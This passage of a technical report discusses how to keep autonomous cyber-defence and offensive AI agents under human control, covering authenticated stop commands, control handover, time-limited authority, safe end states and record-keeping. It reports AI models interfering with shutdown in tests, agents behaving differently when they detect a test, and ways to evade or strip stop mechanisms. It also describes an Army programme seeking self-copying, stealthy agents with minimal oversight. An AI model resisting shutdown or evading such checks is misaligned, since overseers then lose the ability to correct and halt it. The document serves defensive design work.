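| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | Receive the agent's live status and alerts |
| 3 | Control the sensors or other payload | Choose what the agent looks for |
| 4 | Control the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Approve, refuse and reverse its actions |
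| 5 | Launch and recover the aircraft | Install, update and remove the agent |

The levels suit cyber operations because they separate permission to monitor from permission to make changes, and both from permission to install software. They also let a commander give an ally partial control. But an aircraft operator sees a single aircraft, whereas the operator of a cyber agent needs to know where every copy is and what each may still do. The third edition's messages cover cameras, radar, communications relays and stores such as weapons, so a cyber programme would have to write its own messages.

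Even for drones, complying with the agreement doesn't guarantee full interoperability. The current edition, NATO (2017), is almost ten years old, and nations may implement it "in whole or in part". NATO also notes that full interoperability needs proficient operators and a concept of operations, neither of which the agreement covers. A contract that borrows the scheme should therefore name the level for each user.

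OpenC2 is a standard language for sending commands to cyber defences made by different companies. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) was the first approved version, and OASIS is the industry body that maintains it. A command pairs an action with a target. A "producer" sends it, and a "consumer", such as a firewall, carries it out. Arguments can add a start time or a duration. An order to isolate a workstation for 30 minutes might look like this:

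```
{ "action": "contain",
  "target": { "device": { "hostname": "ws-2714" } },
  "args": { "duration": 1800000 } }
```

The duration is in milliseconds. A programmer who assumed seconds and wrote 1800 would reconnect the workstation to the network after 1.8 seconds instead of 30 minutes, so even commands in a standard language need testing on the equipment that will receive them.

With OpenC2, an operator can see each command and the consumer's response, and can reverse a command by sending another. An actuator profile defines which part of the language a given kind of device supports. Because the commands are short and uniform, a run-time monitor can check them easily. But OASIS places sensing, analysis and the choice of a course of action outside the language's scope, so an operator who saw only the command above would not know why the agent chose workstation 2714 or what it planned to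 isolate next. The language also leaves authentication to the systems that carry its messages.

Planning, which OpenC2 omits, is central to the reference architecture for autonomous cyber-defence agents that the NATO research group IST-152 published in 2018. The architecture divides an agent's work into sensing, planning, action, and collaboration with other agents or a central command system, and adds a function for learning. An operator could in principle inspect each part: the agent's model of the network, the plans under consideration, the actions it has taken and the messages it has sent to other agents. If the agent isolated a healthy server, the operator could then find out whether it had misread the sensors or made a bad plan from good data, faults that need different corrections.

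The group designed the architecture for battlefield networks where an agent may be out of contact with people, and the architecture doesn't specify a set of control points for a human controller. Human orders should not travel by the same route as messages between agents, because collaborating agents may negotiate over who does what, and a controller's order to stop is not negotiable. A cyber standard should require orders to bypass the planner and go to the run-time monitor and the switch that carries out the agent's actions.

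A drafter can use STANAG's levels to allocate control, OpenC2 for commands, and the NATO architecture to decide what the display must show, but none of them prevents two people from giving contradictory orders.

### Authenticating commands

NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, covers identity and authorisation for AI agents in business. It criticises giving an agent its user's credentials, because nobody can then tell which of the two acted. The danger is greater in a military system, where an agent with its controller's credentials could approve its own actions. The agent and each controller therefore need separate identities, and the agent must never store or request a controller's secret key.

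NIST also warns against long-lived keys and "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, including a thief. One remedy is to make the sender prove it holds a secret key that is never sent over the network. Another is to make tokens expire quickly. A 24-hour token stolen at a random moment remains usable for 12 hours on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token.

Each command should identify its sender, the copies of the agent it is meant for, and when it expires. It also needs a serial number, so that the agent can reject an old command that an intruder has recorded and sent again. The sender signs all of this with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature with a matching public key. For the offensive agent, the serial number matters more than the expiry time, because the adversary may control the clock. An adversary cannot use the public key to forge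 a command, but one who controls the machine can alter the agent so that it no longer checks signatures.

Because the tokens are short-lived, the controller needs a working server to issue new ones, and an intruder may have disabled it. The stop command should therefore use a longer-lived key stored in a physical device, so that the monitor can verify the command without contacting another server. Widening the agent's limits should require two people's signatures, but stopping it should require only one. An intruder who steals a stop device could then switch off a defence. Keeping the devices few and under guard is a better solution than requiring a second signature, because the second person may be asleep.

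### One controller at a time

To prevent conflicting orders, the system can number each period of control and include that number in every command. If the night controller holds period 41, the day controller's period will be 42. Once period 42 begins, the switch rejects commands marked 41, including any delayed on the network. The stop is exempt, so anyone whose span includes it can use it at any time.

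Several servers must store the current number so that it survives the failure of a management server, but a broken link could then leave two servers with different controllers. With three servers, a change of controller should take effect only when at least two have recorded it. Any two pairs drawn from three servers share at least one server, and that server will not give the same number to two people. The switch should also confirm the number with two servers before it accepts a command, in case the one it usually checks is out of date. The scheme works with one server down. If two are down, control can't change hands, but the monitor still carries out a stop command.

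The controller can't always release control. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a team leader in combat may die or a subordinate may become isolated. The standard should let a named deputy take control if the controller fails to answer two prompts a minute apart, provided a second officer signs. The interface should then alert everyone who can see the agent, because someone with stolen credentials could also use this procedure to take control.

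### What the display should show

The display should show the agent's current aim, its next action and its remaining authority. The aim can take the form of a commander's intent, which officers already know. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, describes this intent as the operation's "purpose, method and end state". The defensive agent's aim might read: "Keep the intruder out of the supply system, by isolating workstations that two sensors report, until six hours pass without a new alert." A controller can judge that aim and notice when the agent's actions no longer fit it.

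The display should show the next action as a step in the agent's plan, with its target, its expected effect and the time left to object. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce the number of prompts. The display should take the action and target from the command held at the switch, so that the operator isn't relying only on the agent's account, and it should label the reason for the action as the agent's own.

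The display should show the agent's remaining authority as both a number of machines and the time before it would reach the limit, because the number alone can mislead. If the monitor will halt new isolations at 90 machines and the agent has isolated 58, 32 remain, but at five machines a second the agent would reach the limit in 6.4 seconds. The display should also show when each class approval expires and who gave it.

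ISO/IEC lists three ways to observe a system: asking it for values, receiving the signals it sends, and watching what it physically does. A standard should require at least two of these. If an agent freezes, its last signal may stay on the screen and look normal. The display should therefore show each value's age beside it and change the value to "unknown" when it is older than a set limit, perhaps 10 seconds for the defensive agent.

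Nearly everything the display shows about the offensive agent will be out of date. If the agent reports every six hours and had used 3.5 of its irreversibility budget of 5 at the last contact, the screen should show usage as "between 3.5 and 5". It should also list the actions the agent may have taken since then, because a commander deciding whether to warn an ally needs to know what the agent could have done by now.

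Alerts need to be ranked so that operators don't miss the important ones. STANAG 4586 divides them into warnings, cautions and advisories, where an advisory is something the crew should know about but that needs no immediate attention. An isolation beyond the agent's limits would be a warning, a class approval about to expire would be a caution, and a completed reconnection would be an advisory.

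### Confirming that a correction worked

When a controller changes the agent's instructions, the display should distinguish four events: the system received the command, verified the sender, applied the change and behaved differently. Many interfaces show only the first three. For example, an "OK" from a firewall confirms that it ran the command, but the agent may have found another way to isolate the same machine.

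Some corrections produce no visible effect for a long time. Suppose the controller tells the agent to leave the medical unit's workstations alone, and these account for 1 in 60 of its proposals. At 120 proposals an hour, the agent would normally propose one every 30 minutes. If proposals arrive at random, the controller would have to see none for 90 minutes before concluding, with 95 per cent confidence, that the order had worked:

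30 × ln 20 ≈ 90 minutes

The system can test the correction more quickly by keeping two decoy machines, one labelled as the medical unit's and one as an ordinary office machine, and sending the agent identical false alarms about both. If the correction worked, the agent proposes isolating only the office decoy. The office decoy is necessary because a crashed agent will also leave the medical decoy alone. The monitor should block any real change to either machine, and the agent must not be able to recognise the decoys, because it could then behave differently during the test.

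If the expected change doesn't appear within a time limit, the display should raise a warning and offer the stop control. The next stage of the specification should define how the stop works and what counts as a safe state.

### A shift handover, step by step

A slow intrusion is under way on the 10,000-machine network. The defensive agent proposes isolating 120 machines an hour. Of these, 108 are workstations covered by the commander's class approval, and 12 are servers that need individual approval. There are now 54 workstations and 4 servers isolated. The shift changes at 06:00.

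| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 05:40:00 | The day controller signs in with a personal credential and can view everything but change nothing. |
| 05:50:00 | The two controllers go through the display. The night controller mentions that a convoy will need one of the supply servers from 06:30. |
| 05:58:00 | The night controller offers control. The offer names the day controller, lists the control points and lapses at 06:00:00. The switch starts no new server isolations. |
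| 05:58:20 | The agent finishes isolating a fifth server, which it had begun before the offer. |
| 05:58:50 | The day controller reads back the aim, the five isolated servers and the one proposal awaiting approval. |
| 05:59:05 | The day controller accepts. Two of the three management servers record period 42, and the switch refuses further commands marked 41. |
| 05:59:15 | The day controller adds the convoy's server to the protected list. |
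| 05:59:20 | The monitor receives a test order to isolate that server and refuses it. |
| 05:59:30 | Server approvals resume. |
| 06:10:00 | The night controller, who has kept view-only access and the stop, signs out. |

The read-back covers the servers but leaves out the workstations, because the agent is still isolating and reconnecting those under the class approval and any count of them would be out of date within a minute. That approval stays in force during the handover so that the intruder doesn't gain an opening. The commander issued it, so it doesn't depend on who is on duty. Any approval the night controller gave personally should lapse at 05:59:05 unless the day controller renews it.

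If the day controller had not accepted by 06:00:00, the offer would have lapsed, the night controller would have remained in charge and server approvals would have resumed. This follows the ISO pattern for a failed change of state, in which the system returns to its original state and can then retry the change or stay there.

The transfer suspended server isolations for 90 seconds, during which 0.3 new proposals would arrive on average. It also kept two controllers on duty together for half an hour, or an hour and a half a day with three shifts. This overlap is the larger burden, and a unit short of staff will be tempted to cut it. But the most important information in this handover, about the convoy, was not on the display, and the conversation at 05:50 was the only chance to pass it on.

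### Handing control to an ally

NATO defines aircraft handover as the transfer of control "from one controlling authority to another", and European developers are trying to make such transfers routine for unmanned systems in general. INTERACT, a project working on an interoperability standard, demonstrated handover in a small simulation with live players, according to defence-industry.eu. The players passed unmanned systems from one control station to another, including stations belonging to an allied nation. A tabletop session can test the messages and the procedure, but not how they perform on a network under attack.

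An ally may take control without taking command. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is authority over some activities of subordinate organisations or others not normally under one's command. The handover offer should therefore state what the ally may do, for how long, and who remains accountable. At Level 4 of the adapted STANAG scheme, the ally could approve and reverse isolations but not update the software.

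While an ally controls the agent, the agent should take only actions that both countries permit. If the owner permits isolating any server but the ally's rules exclude hospital systems, the agent should not isolate hospital systems. Some identity standards now in development would narrow delegated authority in this way as it passes from one agent to the next. The allies also need to exchange public keys before the operation, because it is hard to verify identities over a damaged network during an attack.

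### Work on standards in 2026

NIST has not yet published a finished standard for the identity or control of AI agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent authentication and security. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 responses.

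On 27 October the project published ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. They fit the defensive agent well, particularly the last. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with example designs is due at the end of the project, whose web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so a drafter should search for both terms.)

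In October, NIST, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the steps include shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. Operators of a fielded system also need to confirm containment, and the interface could enforce this by disabling the "resume" control until an independent check has passed.

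ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft standard, numbered 42105, and its public enquiry in Germany ran until 16 February 2026. A European draft, EN 18229-3, is more likely to contain requirements that a buyer can enforce. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as offering both requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The British version, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on 30 July. A military specification that borrows from either draft should copy the wording into its own text, because clause numbers may refer to something different in the final version.

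## Stopping a system and handling lost communications

An order to stop can mean pausing the agent, revoking its permissions, halting it, removing its software or undoing its effects. If the defensive agent developed a fault and wrongly isolated 60 machines, each of these actions would leave a different problem to solve.

| Operation | What happens | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | The agent starts no new isolations but keeps its plan and memory | It can resume with the same faulty plan |
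| Revoke permissions | The management servers refuse its orders | The program is still running and may hold other permissions |
| Halt | The program stops running | Orders it has already sent to firewalls |
| Remove | Staff delete every copy of the software | The 60 machines are still cut off |
| Undo | Staff or a recovery function reconnect the machines | The work that units lost in the meantime |

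A specification should give each operation its own command, deadline and test. The ten-second requirement in the first section covers only new isolations, so an agent could meet it and still leave the 60 machines isolated for a day.

The order of operations also matters, because removing the software first may delete the only list of the machines it isolated. Reconnecting every machine at once may free an intruder. If the agent isolated 58 machines and was wrong about only one, reconnecting them all would release 57 that it was right to isolate. A stop should therefore leave machines isolated by default, except for the essential ones that the recovery function reconnects, and let a person choose which others to reconnect.

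Revoking an agent's permissions or halting it can also take longer than it appears to. If servers accept a ten-minute access token without checking for revocation, the agent can keep using the token for up to ten minutes after the controller revokes its permissions. If the agent has scheduled a firewall to isolate a server in 20 minutes and is then halted, the firewall will still isolate the server unless the stop also cancels pending commands.

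### IEEE 7009 and the AI Act

A fail-safe system moves to a predetermined safe state when part of it fails. *Fail-safe Systems*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, traces the idea to nineteenth-century railway signals, which showed "stop" if a wire broke. In July 2024, IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard that offers methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (IEEE, 2024). Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and notes that it is free to obtain.

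A drafter can cite IEEE 7009 for design methods but still has to define how well a system must fail safely. When the project began, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017) described planned procedures for certifying this ability "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's description of the published standard doesn't mention the scale, so a contract that requires a "strong" rating would need to define its own.

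IEEE's overview adds that the standard focuses on verifying fail-safe components against the "intended fault model". The designer chooses that model, and for a military system it has to include an enemy who causes faults on purpose. It should also include errors in the agent's model of its environment. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), which describes an early draft, lists an inadequate model of the environment as a cause of failure, alongside worn components and environmental stress. An agent with an outdated map of the network may misclassify an unsafe state as safe. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, covers interventions when a system behaves anomalously, but it is still in development.

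Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the procedure allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't bind purely military systems, but this phrase improves on the Pentagon's "disengage or deactivate" because it covers the condition in which the system ends up. However, the Act sets no deadline for the halt, and the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Legislators have also postponed the duty, so a buyer can't assume that a commercial product already has such a stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it will apply from December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement,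 and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a more practical checklist for the clause itself. It asks for the trigger, the response time, the state to reach, the reliability of reaching it, and the most damage that is acceptable on the way. For the defensive agent, the answers might be:

> When the controller orders a stop or the agent's authority lapses, the agent shall start no new isolations after 10 seconds and shall reach the "stopped" state within 60 seconds, in at least 99 per cent of trials. It shall isolate no more than 50 further machines before it stops.

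The clause has two deadlines because blocking harmful actions is usually quicker than reaching a safe state. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also separates these steps. Its protocol blocks the dangerous behaviour immediately, without waiting for a person to read the alert. Where a sudden loss of power would endanger life, as with medical devices, the system then moves to a restricted mode or a verified alternative controller.

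### Stopping a model that does not cooperate

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Whatever the reason, the stop mechanism must work without the model's cooperation. A stop command that the model has to read and carry out is not enough, because the model may not comply.

Sharma and Pursiainen read the AI Act as also calling, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a system cannot override. For the defensive agent, the stop command should go to the switch that carries its orders and to the computers that run it. The switch refuses further orders, the management servers cancel the agent's credentials, and the host computers end its processes. The agent's own account must not have permission to change any of these or to start a copy of the agent elsewhere. The system can warn the model so that it finishes a half-done action, but the deadline should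 apply whether or not it finishes.

Testers can check the stop by replacing the model with a simple program that ignores every instruction and keeps trying to isolate machines. The stop should still meet its deadline. The test is the same whether a person or an automatic trigger gives the order.

The offensive agent can have the same protection only if its model, like its monitor, runs on the operator's own server.

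### WannaCry's stop signal

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between computers around the world, including some in British hospitals, encrypting files and demanding payment. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how the encryption stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered it, as he routinely did to track infections. From then on, when WannaCry reached a new computer and could contact the domain, it exited without encrypting anything.

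Hutchins didn't know at first what registering the domain had done, and a colleague told him it had set off the encryption. He then ran the program twice, and it encrypted files only when he blocked its connection to the domain. He concluded that the domain was probably a botched attempt to detect researchers' test environments rather than a planned kill switch.

Whatever its purpose, the domain acted as a stop signal that anyone could send by registering it. This helped the public, but a similar signal in the defensive agent would let an intruder turn off the network's defences before attacking.

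The stop signal also worked only while the domain's server stayed online, because WannaCry kept running if it got no reply. A railway signal, by contrast, defaults to stop when it fails. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the server, describes repeated attempts to overwhelm the server with traffic. If they had succeeded in the first 48 hours, new infections would have started encrypting files again. The company estimated that the signal averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in about two weeks. That figure depends on assumptions about how often people restart their computers and how many share an address, and the server recorded only about 727,000 distinct addresses of likely victims.

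Many computers could not receive the signal. Stevens (2017), in *WannaCry Killswitch Check Is Not Proxy Aware*, tested WannaCry on a network that reached the internet only through a proxy, an intermediate server that many organisations use for web traffic. WannaCry couldn't contact the domain through the proxy, so it infected the machine. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had also blocked the domain, unwittingly putting their users at greater risk. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised organisations to keep the domain reachable.

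The check ran only when the program started, so it could not interrupt encryption already under way. It was also easy to change. Within days a version with a different domain appeared, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company stopped it by registering that domain too. Kryptos Logic thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original program, and noted that they could just as easily have removed the check. An adversary who captures an offensive agent could remove its stop function in the same way.

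### Authentication can block a genuine stop

If the agent accepts only stop orders signed by the controller, outsiders can't forge one. But a genuine order may then fail because the signing device is broken or locked in a safe, the agent holds an outdated key, or the agent wrongly rejects the order's serial number as old.

Suppose a message gets through nine times in ten, the signing device and the key each work 98 per cent of the time, and the serial-number check works 99 per cent of the time. The chance that a signed stop succeeds is:

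0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.86

An unsigned stop order would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If the controller sends it three times and the losses are independent, at least one message arrives 99.9 per cent of the time. Repeating a signed order helps less, because a wrong key fails on all three attempts. The signed stop then succeeds only about 95 per cent of the time, which means it fails about 50 times as often as the unsigned one.

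Rehearsals can reveal many of these faults in advance. Once a day, the controller can send a signed test order that follows the same route as a real stop order but only makes the monitor report that it would have stopped the agent. A second signing device, with its own key already installed in the monitor, can replace the first if it is lost. Neither measure helps when the network is down or an adversary is blocking messages, so the agent also needs a way to stop when it receives no messages.

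### Time-limited authority

Under time-limited authority, the agent may act only while it holds a current permission, which lapses unless the controller renews it. The agent therefore loses its authority if the controller falls silent. The controller can also stop a misbehaving agent by withholding renewal, so nobody can keep it running by blocking a stop order. Engineers have long used a similar device, the watchdog timer, which restarts a processor if its software stops responding.

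The drawback is that a poor connection also stops a healthy agent. Suppose a permission lasts 15 minutes and the system tries to renew it every 5, with the third try just before expiry. Each successful renewal starts a new 15 minutes. If each try fails independently one time in ten, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. There are 288 tries a day, and a run of failures has to begin after a success, so the expected number of false stops a day is:

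288 × 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.26

That is about one false stop every four days, assuming that staff restart the agent promptly.

A one-hour permission with the same 5-minute tries would lapse only after 12 failures in a row. By the same calculation, a false stop would occur about once in ten million years. However, an agent that has lost its controller would keep its authority for up to an hour instead of 15 minutes. If it isolates 108 workstations an hour under a class approval, it could isolate 108 more before its authority lapsed, compared with 27 under the shorter permission.

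No real network justifies a figure of ten million years, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Real failures cluster, since a damaged cable or an overloaded server stays out of service until somebody fixes it. The table compares three links on which 10 per cent of tries fail. In the second and third rows, this means the link is down for 144 minutes a day.

| How the failures occur | False stops with a 15-minute permission | False stops with a one-hour permission |
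| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | One every 4 days | One in 10 million years |
| In 30-minute outages | 4.8 a day | None |
| In two-hour outages | 1.2 a day | 1.2 a day |

An average failure rate is a poor guide to how often the agent will stop. The drafter should ask for a record of how long outages last on the relevant network, and base the permission on that record and on the harm a stray agent could do.

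The outage record cannot predict failures caused by jamming, because an adversary chooses when the link fails. Blocking renewals for 15 minutes always ends the shorter permission. An intruder could overload the management servers, wait for the defensive agent's authority to lapse and then attack. A longer permission makes this harder but also gives a faulty agent more time to act, so the specification has to make the agent's behaviour after a lapse acceptable even when an enemy has caused it.

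If an agent's permission to operate expires every five minutes, a person renewing it by hand would have to click 288 times a day and would soon stop thinking about it. A server can send the routine renewals instead, as long as a controller is on duty and has not ordered a stop. But the controller should have to confirm every hour or two that they are still supervising, or the server could keep renewing the permission with nobody there. If the permission lapses during an outage, the agent's authority should not return automatically when the link does, because the situation may have changed.

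The offensive agent contacts its controller every six hours, so a 15-minute permission would expire before the agent could renew it. An 18-hour permission would allow three attempts at renewal. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of a false stop during a 72-hour mission is about 0.8 per cent. If a ceasefire began, the controller would send a stop command at the next contact and withhold renewal. Even if the adversary blocked every message, the agent's authority would end within 18 hours of its last renewal. The commander should know this limit before launch and decide whether it is short enough.

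This protection depends on a clock that the adversary may control. A second limit, on the number of actions the agent may take per renewal, would still work if the adversary stopped the clock, but not if they altered the agent.

### What drones do when they lose contact

Drones can also lose contact with their operators, who usually load a plan for this before take-off. The drone may circle, return home, land at once or continue its route. Circling gives the link time to recover but uses fuel. Returning home requires a clear path and reliable position data. Landing at once may suit a small drone over empty fields, but it is dangerous over a crowded street. Continuing the route may allow the drone to complete its mission, but people can no longer call it off.

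Moving to a safe state may itself be dangerous. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects mines without satellite navigation. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land. On the way it could hit equipment or fly too close to a wall, and the worst possible result is a fire or explosion. Its developers therefore carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and checked the return using laboratory experiments and a simulator. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a vehicle's fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the planner assumed.

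*Contingency Planning* requires a fail-safe policy to reach a minimal-risk condition in finite time and to stay within the safety limits throughout the transition. In one method, the vehicle continually checks that a safe route to such a condition still exists. Before each action, a cyber agent can likewise check whether it could finish or reverse the action alone if the link failed halfway through, and it shouldn't start if it could do neither.

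Software cannot return home as a drone does, because it can only send back a copy of itself while the original stays where it was. A drone that flies home has left the adversary's territory, and people can inspect it.

### A safe state inside another party's network

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Staff can check whether the defensive agent on the home network has reached a safe state, but nobody can check this for an offensive agent that has lost its link. Because uncertain states count as unsafe, such an agent can never, strictly speaking, be in a safe state. A specification should therefore name the end state the agent must try to reach and list the harm that may remain, and the commander should accept that harm before launch.

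| End state | In its favour | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt in place | Simple, quick and easy to test | Leaves unfinished changes, open backdoors and software that others can study |
| Go dormant | The mission can resume if the link returns | Nobody can confirm the agent is dormant, and a forged signal might wake it |
| Delete itself | Leaves less for others to reuse | May miss backups, and may destroy the information needed to undo its effects |
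| Restore the target | Repairs harm to the owner and to bystanders | Requires many unsupervised actions and may overwrite newer work |
| Continue with fewer powers | Keeps useful functions running | An adversary can cut the link on purpose to weaken the agent |

Halting an offensive agent in place or making it dormant stops its actions but not their effects. If the agent has shut down a supply server, the server may stay down long after a ceasefire.

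The controller cannot confirm from silence alone that an agent has deleted itself, because an agent captured by the adversary may also send nothing. The controller should therefore count every silent copy as still active until the operator has other evidence.

Restoring the target is the only option that tries to repair the harm, and the most complicated. Suppose the agent changed 20 settings on a server, and the server's administrators have since changed 6 of them. If the agent restores an old backup, it erases their work. A safer rule is to reverse a setting only if it still has the value the agent gave it, which here means reversing 14 and leaving 6 alone. Even then, the 14 old settings may not work with the 6 new ones, so testers should try partial restorations on a replica.

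Continuing with fewer powers suits the defensive agent best. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when uncertainty becomes too great, many safety systems switch to a degraded mode that does less but is guaranteed to be safe. After 15 minutes without a renewal, the defensive agent might lose the power to make new isolations but keep the power to extend existing ones. If it couldn't extend them, workstation isolations would expire after 30 minutes and infected machines would reconnect while nobody was supervising. After an hour, the agent might hand its list of isolated machines to the monitor and halt. An intruder could still cut the link to prevent new isolations, so the unit needs staff who can isolate machines by hand and a second route to the management servers.

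The offensive agent should shut down in stages. When its authority lapses, it should start nothing new against the target and should finish or reverse any half-done action. It can then lie dormant for one more contact period, six hours in this example, in case the link returns. If it receives nothing in that time, it should undo the settings changes it safely can, close its backdoors and delete itself.

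The clean-up takes place on someone else's computers after the permission to attack has lapsed, so the commander has to authorise it separately before launch, with its own list of permitted actions and its own expiry. If everything must end by hour 72, the permission to attack might end at hour 60, leaving six hours to wait and six to clean up.

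## Keeping records of secret operations

When the offensive agent deletes itself at the end of a mission, it also deletes any log it kept on the adversary's machines. If a clinic on the same network lost its patient records around the same time, investigators would need other evidence to find out whether the agent was responsible. A specification therefore has to state which records must outlast the agent, where the operator keeps them and who may read them.

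### What a record has to establish

| Question | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Who authorised what? | The commander's signed limits, and every later approval or refusal |
| Which software acted? | The identity of the copy, and the exact program, model, settings and instructions it was using |
| What did it observe? | The evidence behind each action, with its source and age |
| What did it do? | Each command, its target, the time and the response |
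| Who could have intervened? | The controller on duty, what the display showed, whether the link worked, and how long remained before the action took effect |

Drafters can easily forget the last row. Suppose the log records only that the defensive agent isolated a headquarters server at 02:14:07 and which controller was on duty. A reviewer would probably think the controller was careless. If the log also records that the warning reached the screen at 02:14:05, the reviewer can see that the controller had two seconds to respond, and can ask who chose such a short delay.

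For an agent built on a language model, the record should hold a cryptographic hash of each part that affects its behaviour, including the model, its settings, its standing instructions and the notes it has kept. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A version number doesn't identify all of these parts, and a supplier can change the model without changing the number. The operator must also archive the files, because a reviewer can use a hash to confirm which model acted but can't rebuild the model from it. Each copy of the agent needs its own identity and a note of which copy made it, so that a reviewer can tell which of three copies touched the clinic's server.

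Storage is rarely a problem on the home network. If the defensive agent makes 120 proposals an hour and saves 2 megabytes of sensor data for each, the total is under 6 gigabytes a day. The agent's explanations are also worth keeping, labeled as the agent's own account.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A military specification can use these scales to require a high level for investigators with security clearance and level 0 for the public. The specification also has to add protection against an enemy who tampers with the evidence.

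The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for military use, since an allegation of unlawful attack may surface years later. The Act's rules on remote biometric identification come closest to recording who could have intervened, because they require the log to name the people who verified each result. The logging duty has the same postponed start dates as the duty to provide a way to stop the system. The technical detail should come from ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that was still a draft in 2025, so a drafter should check whether a final version has appeared.

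### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army has asked contractors for a tool whose records would be unusually hard to keep. In October 2026 The Intercept published Sam Biddle's report on a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, based on documents the Army had circulated to potential contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the programme's official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command is developing it with the Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia.

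Some of the requirements are public. A 16 July notice on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website, requested papers on a tool that can navigate infrastructure by itself and identify and neutralise threats or targets. According to CFIC's project page, the agent should also be stealthy and lightweight and work in cloud, contested and air-gapped environments (those with no outside connection), and it "must operate with minimal human oversight".

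The Intercept also saw a question-and-answer document for contractors, which describes the missions as mainly offensive. It defines neutralising a target as disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system. It says the agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they have to make, and destroy themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices them. At an event on 24 June, vendors saw slides of a scenario in which an agent on a laptop finds more targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC.

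All of this describes what the Army wants, and nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the programme is in an early prototyping phase and that the Army narrowed 65 papers to five at an assessment event on 6–8 October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) reports that one candidate was selected on 8 October for a future contract, and Ziua News' *Agenți AI care intră singuri în rețele* (2026) gives 23 November as the date for a finished prototype. No larger outlet appears to have confirmed either claim.

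The head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Eubank, told reporters in August that "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. His statement does not necessarily contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, because he was describing agents already in use and the documents describe a future tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would keep the agents from doing unintended damage.

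Each of the requested features has a military purpose, and each makes the agent harder to govern:

| Requested feature | Reason for it | What it makes harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal human oversight | The agent can act quickly and without a link | Observation, because nobody sees a mistake before it takes effect |
| Few, hidden transmissions | Traffic can reveal the agent | Observation and stopping, because reports are old and a stop order waits for the next contact |
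| Self-copying | The agent can reach machines that its operators cannot | Stopping and review, because every copy needs its own stop and its own record |
| Self-deletion | The adversary has less to study or reuse | Review, because both the log and the software disappear |

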